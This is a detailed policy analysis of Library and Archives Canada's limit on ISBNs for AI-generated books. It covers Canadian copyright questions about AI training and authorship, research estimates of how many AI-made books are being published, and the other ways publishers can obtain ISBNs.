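LAC could instead refuse ISBNs only to books in which AI had played some part. The survey can't show how many books that would cover, but the number would be large if a grammar checker counted. The Writers' Union points out that many ordinary writing tools now have some AI built in. An author who used one would have to go without an ISBN or make a false declaration, so scrupulous authors would be the most likely to lose out.

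The trade is far from enthusiastic about AI, but it doesn't appear to favour a ban either. In the 2025 survey, 86% of respondents worried about inadequate controls on the use of copyrighted material, and nearly half said their organisations were using AI. Many of those worried must therefore work for organisations that use it. LAC's exemption for support tasks at least lets them declare honestly that a human wrote the book.

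## The copyright concerns behind the rule

The "copyright threats" in the Global News headline could mean three things. AI companies copy books to train their models, often without permission. A book written by AI may have no legal author, and therefore no copyright. Some AI-made books also imitate books by real authors.

Many people object to all three, but each can occur without the others. A company could pay for every book it trains on and still sell a tool that writes novels nobody owns. A customer could use that tool to write a novel unlike any other, or to copy a bestseller. The federal government divided the issues in roughly the same way when it consulted the public on copyright and generative AI.

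### Training AI on books

A developer trains a language model by gathering an enormous amount of text and adjusting the model until it is good at predicting what comes next. This requires copying the text, at least into a dataset. Canadian law gives the copyright owner the sole right to reproduce a book or any substantial part of it. One submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada argues that developers copy all or most of each work and therefore need a licence.

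The Copyright Act has no specific exception for AI training, so developers have to rely on general ones. FICPI Canada, an association of intellectual property attorneys, discussed two of these in its submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The first allows copies made for a technological process, provided they last only as long as the process does. FICPI notes that if a system is trained continuously, there may be an argument that the process never ends.

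The second is fair dealing, a right to use a work without permission for certain purposes, including research, as long as the use is fair. The leading case is *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), in which legal publishers sued over photocopies that a Toronto law library made for lawyers. The Supreme Court of Canada sided with the library. It called fair dealing a right of users and held that research for a profit-making law practice is still research. The copyright blogger HPK (2026) asks why other businesses that have to do research shouldn't have the same right.

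An AI company could ask the same thing, but it would also have to show that its copying was fair. The Supreme Court listed six factors for judging fairness, including the purpose of the copying, the amount copied, the alternatives available and the effect on the original work. The law library usually copied a single case or article for a single lawyer. An AI developer copies huge numbers of whole books, and its product can write books that compete with them, but it doesn't make the copies for anyone to read. No Canadian court has yet decided how these factors apply to AI training.

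An Ontario court may be the first in Canada to rule on training generative AI with copyrighted material. The Toronto Star and other news publishers sued OpenAI there in November 2024, according to the University of Alberta's *Issues and Selected Commentary Regarding Generative AI*. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in the United States. BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) reports that the Ontario Court of Appeal rejected that argument on 13 November 2026, and calls the case the first of its kind in Canada.

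After two years, the courts have decided only where to hear the case. The law firm Cassels notes that the lower court left open whether the Copyright Act applies to what OpenAI did outside Canada. If OpenAI copied the articles on American servers, the publishers could lose even if the court agrees that the copying was unfair.

Other lawsuits are at an earlier stage. In the same month, CanLII, which runs a free database of Canadian court decisions, sued Caseway AI in British Columbia over bulk downloading from its website. In September 2026, SOCAN, Canada's largest member-owned music rights organisation, sued the music generator Suno, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SOCAN sues Suno, alleges AI company copies Canadian music without paying creators* (2026).

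In the United States, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian authors & publishers* (2025), from ANEL, Quebec's association of book publishers, treats the sum as evidence of what books are worth to AI companies. The sum at least shows what one company would pay to end a lawsuit. However, the settlement is not a court ruling, and even an American ruling would not bind Canadian courts.

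LAC's limit on ISBNs has no effect on whether developers copy books to train AI, because the limit applies to publishers and developers don't need an ISBN to copy a book. LAC also doesn't ask how developers trained the AI tools it permits. If a novelist checks her grammar with a model trained on pirated novels, LAC would still count that as a support task.

### What Ottawa has done about copyright

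The federal government first asked about AI and copyright in 2021, when many respondents thought it was too early to say much. It asked again between October 2023 and January 2024, after ChatGPT had appeared. In February 2025 it published a summary of the answers, the *What We Heard Report*. *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies* (Khan, 2025) describes the views in the summary as sharply divided.

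Writers and publishers want AI companies to ask permission and pay. The Walrus quotes the novelist Kathryn Kuitenbrouwer, who felt sick when she discovered that pirated copies of her book *All the Broken Things* had been used to develop AI. AI companies replied that training doesn't infringe copyright. Google told the government that the law already exempts training but asked for an explicit exemption anyway, according to paNOW's *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy* (2026). Cohere, a Canadian AI company, also wanted the law to make clear that training is legal. These requests suggest that the companies are less sure of the current law than they sound.

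Libraries don't belong clearly to either side. The Canadian Federation of Library Associations told Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada that libraries support building datasets to train AI for research. It complained that large scholarly publishers make libraries pay several times for different uses of the same material. The University of New Brunswick's libraries, in their own submission to the department, wanted access to good language models and saw their collections as a foundation for developing AI. A research library can therefore want to pay less for using text in AI than its publishers want to charge.

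FICPI and the video game industry asked the government not to change the law. FICPI argued that technology changes too quickly for Parliament to write a rule for each new development, and that judges could apply the existing principles. That keeps the law flexible, but somebody has to pay for a lawsuit before anyone knows what the law is, which a large news company can afford to do and most novelists can't.

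In April 2026 the House of Commons heritage committee, which had studied AI's effects on culture, sided with the writers and publishers. It recommended an opt-in system, under which a developer may not train on a novel until the rights holder agrees. The European Union has an opt-out system, under which a developer may generally mine a work unless the rights holder has reserved the right. The Canadian Animation Guild cited the EU system with approval in its submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The difference matters most for authors who don't follow copyright policy, because an opt-in system protects them even if they do nothing.

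The committee can only make recommendations, and the government didn't take this one up in its national AI strategy of June 2026. The strategy includes $2.3 billion in new and expanded funding and aims to get more Canadians using AI. The word "copyright" doesn't appear in its 50 pages, although the minister for AI had promised the summer before to address it. The government told people to "stay tuned", according to the Global News article *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’*.

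In response, the industry groups News Media Canada and the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, whose members include book publishers, asked the government to state that it won't create a broad copyright exception for text and data mining, the large-scale computer analysis used in training AI. Marie-Julie Desrochers, who directs the coalition, told The Canadian Press that such a statement would help a market in licences develop. That is plausible, because a company has little reason to buy a licence if Parliament might soon make the same use free.

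Both groups pointed to Australia, where the government had made such a statement. Australia's position may be less settled now, as Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, reports growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal there. In Canada, the groups took some comfort from earlier comments by the culture minister, Marc Miller, which they thought were close to their own position.

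There is little sign of legislation. Law professor Michael Geist's list of the main digital bills before Parliament in late October includes police access to data, social media, AI regulation and privacy, but not copyright (Geist, 2026, *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*). Canada also has no general AI statute. An earlier bill did not pass, so the Copyright Act and other general laws apply, as ANEL (2026) explains in a brief on AI regulation.

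Library and Archives Canada (LAC) wrote its rule while it was still unsettled whether training AI on copyrighted works requires permission and whether anyone owns the copyright in an AI-written novel. LAC can decide who gets an ISBN, but only Parliament and the courts can settle those questions.

### Skill and judgment

Copyright in Canada arises automatically when someone creates an original work, and the author is normally its first owner. The 2004 photocopying case also set the test for "original". The library's side argued that some of the publishers' material, such as the summaries printed above court decisions, was not protected by copyright.

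Some earlier judges had protected any work that took enough labour, while others had required a spark of creativity. The Supreme Court chose a standard in between. A work is original if it isn't a mere copy and its author exercised skill and judgment in expressing an idea. Skill means using one's knowledge, trained aptitude or practised ability. Judgment means discernment, such as comparing different ways of doing something and choosing one. The result needn't be novel, but the effort can't be so trivial that it is purely mechanical, like changing a text's font.

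The summaries passed this test because their writers had to decide what mattered in each decision and how to express it. The publishers' reprints of the judges' reasons were not original works, because the publishers had made only small corrections and additions.

Copyright in an AI-written book depends on who exercised the skill and judgment. The woman who has an AI draft her memoir and then rewrites every line chose the published words herself, so she has a good claim to them. The man in Halifax chose the genre of his detective novel and perhaps its setting, but the AI produced almost everything a reader sees. His claim is weak because copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself.

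Copyright is harder to decide for a writer who spends a year steering an AI through 200 revisions. According to the government's consultation paper, Canadian case law requires an author to be "a natural person who exercises skill and judgment". That rules out the AI as an author but leaves open how much the person has to do. FICPI thinks judges could already examine whether a set of prompts took enough skill and judgment. If so, this writer might qualify for copyright even though the man in Halifax does not.

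Copyright can also cover one part of a book and not another. In a storybook with human-written text and AI illustrations, for example, the Canadian Animation Guild would protect the text but not the pictures. A judge could do the same under the existing test, so copyright is more flexible here than a limit that applies to the whole book.

### The AI named as co-author

A dispute about a picture may produce the first Canadian ruling on the subject. Ankit Sahni put a photograph he had taken of a sunset into an AI painting app called RAGHAV, chose Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style, and set how strongly the app should apply it. The app produced SURYAST. In December 2021 the Canadian Intellectual Property Office registered a copyright in the picture and listed Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors.

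Nobody at the office had decided that software can be an author. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, explains that the office doesn't verify what applicants enter and that its online system issues certificates instantly. The register therefore mostly records what applicants have claimed. LAC would face the same problem if it accepted declarations of human authorship without checking them.

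Sahni calls his applications in several countries "legal test cases". The United States refused to register the picture because it lacked human authorship. India registered it with both authors and later issued a notice of withdrawal. In Canada, the office told CIPPIC that it wouldn't change the register and that the clinic should go to court.

On 8 July 2024, CIPPIC applied to the Federal Court for a declaration that the picture has no copyright or, failing that, that Sahni is its only author (CIPPIC, 2024). Either outcome would remove RAGHAV as an author, but only the first would leave the picture free for anyone to use.

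CIPPIC argues that an AI can't exercise skill and judgment because it only computes. CIPPIC adds that the Federal Court of Appeal has confirmed that authors must be human. In its view, Sahni isn't the author either, since he supplied an idea and made a few mechanical choices. Sahni replies that he used skill and judgment in taking the photograph, and that RAGHAV made its own contribution by choosing the colours and brushstrokes. He also points out that the Copyright Act allows a film to have a "maker" who isn't human.

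The point about films is weak. Under the Act, a film's maker is the person who makes the arrangements for it. That person can be a company but not software, and a maker isn't the same as an author. Sahni's case for his own authorship is better. A photographer also points a machine at something, adjusts some settings and lets it produce the image, and photographs can have copyright. CIPPIC has to show that choosing a photograph, a painting and a number is more trivial than that. It probably is, because a photographer can largely foresee the picture, while Sahni left the brushwork to the app. His sunset photograph can have its own copyright whether or not the picture made from it does.

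The court may not reach these arguments. CIPPIC doesn't own a competing copyright, so it must first show that it is an "interested person" entitled to challenge the registration. HPK calls the application interesting and apparently unprecedented on this point. Sahni takes no position on whether CIPPIC qualifies, but he wants the court to consider only whether the office was right to issue the certificate.

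The case is moving slowly. In June 2026 the court allowed Music Publishers Canada to intervene, and the group filed its submissions on 15 July. It argues that only a human can be an author, but that judges should look case by case at how a creator used AI. Neither CIPPIC nor Music Publishers Canada has reported a ruling. Because the case concerns three inputs to a painting app, even a clear ruling might not help much with a novel written over 200 revisions.

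FICPI warns that if AI works were denied copyright, people who copied a human author's novel could claim that an AI wrote it, and the novelist would then have to prove otherwise. The Copyright Act gives her some protection, because courts presume that a work has copyright unless the other side proves that it doesn't. But the claim will sound more plausible as AI-written novels become more common.

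An ISBN has no bearing on copyright, so LAC's limit doesn't change who owns an AI-written novel. But if LAC created a form for reporting AI-generated books, anyone who filled it in honestly would supply evidence against their own copyright.

### Whether LAC's terms already exclude AI-written books

One could argue that LAC didn't need a new rule, because its terms already require publishers to hold the rights in what they publish. A novel without a human author may have no copyright, which would leave its publisher with no rights to hold. That publisher couldn't truthfully accept the terms, and so couldn't get an ISBN.

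The first step is weaker than it looks, partly because of a drafting error in Library and Archives Canada's terms for creating an account. Publishers must agree that they are "legally authorized to publish hold the intellectual property rights for of" their publications, which looks like two versions of a sentence run together, one about being authorized to publish and the other about holding rights. The terms for requesting ISBNs require only that publishers be legally authorized to publish the works and control their content.

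A publisher can be authorized to publish a book without owning its copyright. Many publishers have only a licence from the author, who keeps the copyright. Lucy Maud Montgomery died in 1942, and *Anne of Green Gables* is in the public domain in Canada, so any press can print it. LAC's list of ineligible products doesn't include reprints of classics. If publishers had to hold the rights in every text, a new paperback of *Anne* would be ineligible too, unless the press could rely on the rights in something it had added, such as an introduction.

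The requirement to control the content does not justify excluding the Halifax man's AI novel while allowing *Anne of Green Gables*. If control means being able to stop others from publishing the same text, neither book meets the requirement. If it means deciding what goes into the edition, the man has as much control as anyone.

The one real difference between the two books is that a press reprinting *Anne* knows that nobody owns the text, while the man in Halifax can't be sure of that about his. His AI may have reproduced passages from a novel in its training data without the copyright owner's permission, which could put him in breach of LAC's terms without his knowing it. But that would depend on what is in his particular book, and a human plagiarist would be in the same position.

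The second step, that the novel has no copyright, also depends on a question the Federal Court hasn't answered. If the whole argument were right, LAC's limit would be a ban. LAC more likely wrote its copyright terms to keep out people who publish other people's books without permission.

### Lookalike books

The journalist Catherine Tsalikis spent about four years on a biography of the Canadian politician Chrystia Freeland. Toronto Life's *She has a history of taking on powerful men* reports that Tsalikis had worried about keeping up with the headlines. When Freeland suddenly resigned as deputy prime minister and finance minister in December 2024, Tsalikis rushed the book out just before Christmas.

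When Tsalikis looked on Amazon to see how her book, *Chrystia: From Peace River to Parliament Hill*, was selling, she found *Chrystia from Peace River: A Small-Town Girl's Journey to Parliament Hill* directly below it. The second book's cover showed a Freeland lookalike, and its author had the same first name as Tsalikis. CBC News' *Canadian authors warn readers that AI dupes of their books are popping* (2025) presented it as one of several AI imitations of Canadian authors' books. On an e-book forum, ownedbycats quoted the part of the story that gives both titles.

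The imitation may not infringe copyright, although it looks as if it does. Nobody owns the facts of Freeland's life, and anyone may write her biography. Copyright rarely protects a short title, and it doesn't protect an author's style or voice. Bloomberg Law's *Fake Books on Amazon Drive Authors to Shield Their Names From AI* makes this point about style and voice in American law, and Canadian law also protects expression rather than ideas.

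Tsalikis would have a copyright claim if the other book had copied a substantial part of hers, even if the copying wasn't word for word. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada found that a children's television series had infringed an artist's copyright by taking a substantial part of his characters and their world, although the producers had changed many details. An AI paraphrase that followed Tsalikis's book chapter by chapter, using her selection of scenes and her way of telling them, might also infringe, but a text that an AI put together from old news stories would not infringe her copyright. The CBC's summary describes the title, cover and author's name, none of which would show where the text came from.

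Her better complaint may be that the book could deceive buyers. Canadian law allows a business to sue for "passing off" when someone damages it by misleading customers into mistaking other goods for its own. Tsalikis or her publisher, House of Anansi Press, might argue that the title, the cover and the first name together misled buyers in this way. This would be harder to prove for a new book than for a famous one, because the publisher would have to show that buyers already associated the title with its edition. Suing would also be expensive, and the imitator may be hard to find.

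ANEL complains that such books take over authors' identities, cost them income and mislead buyers. Only the lost income has much to do with copyright, and only if someone copied protected text. InsideHook's *AI-Generated Books on Amazon Are Hurting Authors and the Publishing Industry* describes an author who found a cover with his name and a photograph of a different man. The cover misuses his name whether or not the text inside resembles anything he wrote.

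Other AI-made books don't imitate a particular book. Before the federal election of April 2025, roughly 30 such books about Mark Carney and six about Pierre Poilievre appeared on Amazon, according to The Peak. The journalist Kashmir Hill found one about herself, according to FlowingData (2026). The people in these books may have reason to complain about errors or the use of their names, but copyright doesn't cover the facts of a person's life.

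An AI can also copy work without its user intending it to. The Canadian Animation Guild argues that artists generally know when they are plagiarising, while someone using an AI tool can't inspect the training data and may not recognise a copied drawing. Similarly, a publisher may not recognise a paragraph that an AI copied from a novel the publisher has never read. Copyright law generally doesn't excuse unintentional infringement, so publishers of AI-written books take on a risk they can't easily measure.

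This is the only one of the three copyright problems that a limit on ISBNs could reduce, and only in some cases. The Peak mentions a supposed author credited with 550 books, on subjects from the British Empire to air fryer recipes. A limit could hold back such an author if they depended on free Canadian ISBNs. But the imitation of Tsalikis's biography was a single book, which would need only one or two ISBNs. And if a person had written it, with the same title and cover, LAC's rule on AI wouldn't have applied.

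## How many books are made with AI

A limit on ISBNs makes the most sense if AI has sharply increased the number of books. That is hard to check because most AI-made books have no label. Amazon asks authors to report AI-generated content but doesn't show their answers to buyers. Researchers have therefore either counted all new books and looked for an unusual rise, or run samples through AI detectors, which estimate how likely a text is to be AI-generated.

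### Bowker's ISBN count

Bowker's count of self-published fiction in the United States rose from 306,781 ISBNs in 2024 to 477,104 in 2025, a 56% increase. CBC News reported these figures in spring 2026, in an article that ownedbycats (2026) quoted at length on an e-book forum. A Bowker spokesperson told CBC that it might be reasonable to assume, but not prove, that AI tools had made it easier for people to publish stories.

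The increase is smaller, at 42%, when measured from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Bowker registered 335,428 self-published fiction ISBNs that year, according to Publishers Weekly's *Self-Publishing Is Thriving, According to Bowker Report* (2023), so 2024 was a weak year. Bowker's totals also swing for reasons unrelated to AI. Self-published titles of all kinds fell by 15% in 2021, and Bowker attributed a huge spike in 2019 to a large order from one self-publishing platform.

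Fiction was only part of the increase in 2025. The total number of self-published books with ISBNs rose by 38.7%, to more than 3.5 million, while the number of traditionally published ones rose by 6.6%, according to Publishers Weekly's *Book Output Topped 4 Million in 2025* (2026). The third-largest self-published category, after fiction and children's non-fiction, was games and activities, with 354,684 titles. LAC would refuse ISBNs to many of these whether or not they were made with AI.

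Andrew Kovacs, a marketing manager at Bowker, suggested several causes. New tools help authors write, distribute and market their books, and self-publishing companies now sell services that only traditional publishers used to offer. It has also become easier to publish a title in several formats, which inflates the count because each format has its own ISBN.

Bowker's count is also too low because it leaves out Kindle e-books that have only Amazon's own identifier. Publishers Weekly's *Self-Published ISBNs Hit 786,935 in 2016* described this omission in an earlier year's figures. If AI-made books appear mainly as Kindle e-books, the count could miss most of them.

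### New e-books on Amazon

For *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), the economists Reimers and Waldfogel searched Amazon's 30 book categories for new English-language e-books, month by month, and recorded how many results Amazon reported. The total stayed at around 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. They counted only e-books, so extra print formats couldn't inflate the figure.

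To find out how much of this involved AI, they drew a random sample of 48,193 books and ran a 1,000-word preview of each through a detector made by Pangram Labs. They counted a book as AI if the detector found any AI text in its preview. The detector classified about 95% of the previews as either entirely human or entirely AI.

The table sets their results beside Bowker's count of self-published books in the United States.

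| Year | Self-published books with ISBNs | Share of new Amazon e-books with detected AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,459,367 | Close to zero |
| 2023 | 2,637,565 | Rose to 30% |
| 2024 | 2,545,885 | Rose to 45% |
| 2025 | 3,529,980 | Rose above 60% |

The ISBN count fell in 2024, even though nearly half of Amazon's new e-books contained detectable AI text by then. Reimers and Waldfogel concluded that the influx was largely digital and centred on Amazon. But their ISBN figures stopped at 2024, and the count jumped in 2025. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether AI-made books reached the ISBN system late or the jump is another swing in Bowker's count.

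Two checks support the detected shares. First, the detector found almost no AI in books from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write one, which suggests that it doesn't often mistake human prose for AI. Second, the shares fit the release figures. If people had kept publishing 100,000 e-books a month and AI accounted for the rest of the 300,000 released, AI's share would be two-thirds, close to what the detector found. This second check is weaker because it assumes that human output would have stayed flat without AI. Releases were already rising slowly before ChatGPT, to about 120,000 a month by late 2022, according to a chart in *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the research.

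These figures can't show how many of the books LAC would call primarily AI-generated, because a preview is only a small part of a book. The first thousand words could be an AI-written introduction to a cookbook of the chef's own recipes, or a human-written opening to a novel that AI finished.

Growth was very uneven across subjects. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, the number of new travel titles grew ninefold, sports and outdoors almost sevenfold, and self-help fivefold. Literature and fiction grew by only about 30%, although romance tripled. Guidebooks seem to have changed more than fiction, even though fiction ISBNs made the news. Travel was also among Bowker's five largest self-published categories in 2025.

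### Whole novels

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the full texts of 14,419 genre fiction e-books, nearly all self-published, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They split each book into short passages and ran these through a newer version of Pangram's detector. It flagged more than a quarter of the passages in 20% of the books, a smaller share in another 17%, and none in 63%.

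The researchers also tried other cut-offs. In 15% of the books, more than half the passages were ones the detector didn't label as human-written. That cut-off is the nearest to LAC's "primarily", but the match is only rough, because those passages could include a novelist's own paragraphs if AI had reworked them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues took the detector's error rate from Pangram's own evaluation, in which the detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. If a novel has 200 passages and each has a separate 0.04% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 8% of entirely human novels would have at least one passage flagged by mistake. Those novels would end up in the group with a little AI text, so that group is the least reliable of the three. Such errors would almost never cause more than a quarter of a human novel to be flagged.

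Detectors may also be less accurate for some kinds of book. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of how readers voice suspicions in their reviews, notes that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced. A memoir that AI drafted and a person rewrote line by line is harder to classify than one copied straight from a chatbot.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' figure of a fifth is much lower than the 60% that Reimers and Waldfogel found, even though both teams used Pangram. Much of the gap comes from what they counted. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only fiction, where AI is less common than in travel or computing, and averaged over three years in which its use was rising. They also left out books that had hardly sold, which probably removed many AI-made ones. Reimers and Waldfogel counted a book as AI if its preview contained any AI text. Under a similarly broad definition,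 37% of the novels in the other study would count.

### Kobo's rejections

The Canadian e-book company Kobo rejected 45% of the titles submitted to its self-publishing service in 2025. The Next Web's *Kobo rejected 45% of self-published books last year, mostly over AI* (2026) reports that chief executive Michael Tamblyn attributed more than 80% of those rejections to very poor books that were plainly AI-generated. Those books would be at least 36% of all submissions. Tamblyn told CBC that AI would barely have been a factor in earlier years.

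Retellings have overstated the number. Holloway's headline, *Kobo CEO Reveals 45% of Self-Published Submissions Rejected for Suspected AI Content*, attributes the whole 45% to AI, but Holloway quotes Tamblyn as saying that "most of those rejections" were for AI, "best we could tell".

Even 36% isn't AI's share of the submissions. Kobo tested AI detectors, but they regularly mislabelled human writing as AI and the reverse, so it relies mainly on quality. One book it caught was a collection of 10,000 apple pie recipes from around the internet. The figure could leave out a competent AI-written thriller and include a clumsy first novel by a person. Nobody outside the company can estimate how often either happens, because Kobo hasn't published the total number of submissions, a full breakdown of its reasons or its method for deciding that AI wrote a book.

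### Applying the figures to Canada

None of these figures is specifically Canadian. Kobo is based in Toronto but takes books from authors in many countries. The most useful numbers for judging LAC's rule would be how many ISBNs ISBN Canada assigns each year, how many new accounts it opens, and how many publishers ask for unusually large blocks. ISBN Canada's notice about a large number of requests suggests that demand has risen, but it can't be compared with Bowker's counts.

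American ISBN figures may be a poor guide to Canada because Americans have to pay for ISBNs and Canadians don't. An American with forty AI-written novels has a good reason to publish without them, so AI-made books could show up in ISBN Canada's requests sooner than in Bowker's totals. The difference is smaller for Americans who get ISBNs through a platform that buys in bulk.

### Published, sold and read

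Most AI-made books find few buyers. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, the 20% of novels with substantial AI text accounted for 12% of sales in the period around their release. They mention an author called Coral Hart who reportedly published more than 200 romances in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per book. But by the second quarter of 2026, novels with substantial AI text accounted for about 20% of the sample's sales, up from almost nothing in early 2023.

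Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for most of their books, so they used the number of reader ratings instead, after checking on other data that ratings and sales are correlated. Books with detected AI averaged 6 ratings, while human-written books averaged 82. Part of the gap exists because AI-made books are newer. After adjusting for time on sale, AI-made books still had about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month.

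Most of the gap comes from who uses AI. Newcomers use it far more than established authors, and among established authors the less successful use it more. When the economists compared books the same author had made with and without AI, only a little over a third of the gap remained. It also shrank between 2023 and 2025, probably because the AI models improved.

The number of ratings measures popularity, not quality. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) replaced "Quality" with "Usage" in the title of their latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. Chakrabarty and colleagues assessed the writing more directly by measuring how much of a book consists of rare phrases that already appear in a few earlier books. The share was 45% among the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, 38% among the top 50 without any, and 19% among a separate group of 200 books that had won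 or been nominated for major literary prizes. By this measure, self-published bestsellers were fairly derivative even without AI.

Readers might still gain from a wider choice of books. Economists measure such gains as consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half. By May they could separate AI-made books from the rest, and they put the gain at about 7% for 2025. In the latest version, they describe the gain only as modest.

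The economists' model could only show that AI helps readers, because it assumes that every extra book adds at least a little value and leaves out the time readers spend sifting through bad ones. It also counts a one-star rating as use, so a furious review from someone who bought the imitation of Tsalikis's biography by mistake would count as evidence that people wanted the book.

The evidence is less encouraging for authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of books released in their sample grew 38-fold in about three years, while quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. The 38-fold figure exaggerates the growth because it is a running total that starts from zero in January 2023. It would have reached 13-fold even if the number of releases had been the same every quarter. Their comparison of early revenue is fairer. In seven of eight genres, novels without AI text that came out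 in 2025 earned less per book around their release than those from 2023. The exception was the group of fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI had spread latest and least, and where revenue per book rose by 35%.

This fits the idea that AI-made novels take money from human-written ones, but the researchers present it only as a correlation across eight genres. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before ChatGPT have been publishing more since 2024. Both can be true if those authors are earning less from each book.

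The number of AI-made books an author publishes is a poor guide to the author's sales. The most prolific authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample released dozens a year. The pen name with the highest revenue from AI-made books brought in $1.7 million in a year from eight titles, before Amazon's cut.

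## What a limit on ISBNs can and cannot restrict

A limit on ISBNs restricts a book only if its publisher needs an ISBN and can't easily get one elsewhere. Print books for ordinary bookshops come closest to meeting both conditions. Kindle e-books, where Reimers and Waldfogel found the influx of AI-made books, don't need an ISBN.

### Where a book needs an ISBN

Bookshops need ISBNs most, because they depend on them to order books and ring up sales. A novelist can still persuade a local shop to take a few copies without an ISBN and record the sales by hand, but chains and wholesalers have no practical way to handle such a book.

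A wholesaler may refuse a book even if it has an ISBN. Many independent bookshops and libraries get their stock through the American company Ingram. Foster, in *Publishing's Thoughts on AI*, quotes the guidelines of IngramSpark, Ingram's service for small publishers, which prohibit content "created using automated means", including AI. As written, this is stricter than LAC's rule, though Foster finds its practical effect unclear. Jane Friedman quotes a softer version, under which Ingram may refuse such books. She adds that Amazon's authors can get free distribution through Ingram by ticking a box. An AI-written paperback could reach bookshops that way unless Ingram caught it.

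Librarians can catalogue a book that has no ISBN, as they do with books printed before the late 1960s, but they are less likely to hear about it if it has no catalogue record before publication.

Where authors need an ISBN to be paid for library loans, they receive nothing for loans of a book without one. Quebec's sales tax exemption for books also requires an ISBN, although Bibliothèque et Archives nationales du Québec doesn't say that the number must be Canadian.

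The Giller Foundation and the Writers' Trust have their own rules barring AI-written works from their awards, The Canadian Press reports. In September 2026 the Canada Council for the Arts was still drawing up a policy for the Governor General's Literary Awards. An AI-written novel is ineligible for the Giller with or without an ISBN, so LAC's limit doesn't affect its eligibility. Bodies that give grants or pay authors for library loans could also exclude AI-written books without waiting for LAC.

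Which country's agency issued an ISBN hardly matters for selling the book. Under the international rules, a book keeps its ISBN wherever it is sold and whoever distributes it, and a shop in Winnipeg can scan a German ISBN as easily as a Canadian one.

### Getting a number somewhere else

A Canadian with an AI-written book has several ways to publish it without a number from LAC.

| Route | Price of the number | What the publisher gives up |
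|---|---|---|
| Kindle e-book with Amazon's own identifier | Free | Sales through shops that order by ISBN |
| Paperback with an ISBN that Amazon supplies | Free | Using that number on any other platform |
| American company that buys from Bowker | US$125 for one, US$295 for ten | The cost of running the company |
| Foreign publisher that takes on the book | Nothing for the author | Some control and part of the income |

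The second route fits the international rules, under which the registrant of an ISBN is usually the publisher but in exceptional cases can be an intermediary acting for the publisher.

The third needs a company because a Canadian can't order a number from Bowker. The International ISBN Agency's *ISBN assignment* tells publishers to apply to the agency where they are based, whatever language the book is in. A foreign publisher can't sell its spare numbers to a Canadian either, since the rules forbid resale and transfer. But if a company in Ohio really is the publisher, and takes responsibility for the content and the financial risk, the book gets an American ISBN and can be sold in Toronto.

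Anyone who opens an account with Library and Archives Canada (LAC) promises not to use "multiple profiles or third parties" to avoid its limits. LAC probably meant friends and relatives who open accounts on a publisher's behalf, but read literally, the promise could also cover a publisher who reaches the limit and then takes a free ISBN from Amazon for the next book. Either way, losing an account is a weak threat to someone who can't get any more ISBNs from it, and the promise doesn't bind people who never opened an account.

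### One novel and 500 titles a year

The man in Halifax wants two ISBNs for his AI-drafted detective novel. If LAC grants them, the limit has had no effect. If LAC refuses, he can still publish the paperback and the e-book through Amazon, which provides identifiers for both at no charge. He would be unable to register the paperback under his own imprint, and independent bookshops probably wouldn't stock it, though they were unlikely to stock an unknown author's book anyway.

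An operation that produced 500 AI-written titles a year, each as a paperback and an e-book, would need 1,000 ISBNs. Almost any limit would stop it from getting them all from LAC. Amazon's cap of three new titles a day wouldn't stop it, because it would average fewer than 1.4 titles a day. Even if Amazon counted the paperback and the e-book separately, the average would be 2.7 a day, and the operation could stay under the cap by spreading out its uploads.

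If the operation wanted its own numbers, it could set up an American company. At Bowker's price for blocks of ten, 1,000 ISBNs would cost US$29,500, or US$59 a title, and discounts on larger blocks would lower that. The romance author Coral Hart reportedly sold about 250 copies of each book, and at that rate the ISBNs would add at most 24 cents per copy. That is a real expense for a business with thin margins, but the operation can avoid it by selling only Kindle e-books.

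The limit could do more harm to a publisher that is clearly not a book mill. A small press in Cape Breton, for example, might want to publish its ten picture books in Gaelic, Mi'kmaw, Ukrainian and Punjabi, each in two formats. It might have AI draft the translations and pay native speakers to correct them. The press would have to ask for 80 ISBNs, because each language and format needs its own, and LAC would probably count the translations as primarily AI-generated. The International Publishers Association's *IPA represented at the ISBN Annual General Meeting in Rabat, Morocco*, a report on a 2023 meeting of ISBN agencies, gives books in languages with few speakers as an example of AI's benefits.

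This press sells to schools and libraries, which order by ISBN, and it wants its own name on the books. It would also probably tell LAC the truth about the translations. These things make it more dependent on LAC than the operation with 500 titles. LAC could make an exception, since it hasn't committed to a figure, but the press can't know whether LAC will do so when it plans its list.

A shortage of ISBNs could also lead to misuse. A press that needs 80 ISBNs and gets 40 may put the same one on both the paperback and the e-book, which breaks the international standard that LAC requires it to follow. The trade already has trouble with digital editions, so BISG's *Policy 1101* (2026), which BookNet Canada endorses, sets out who should assign their ISBNs and how.

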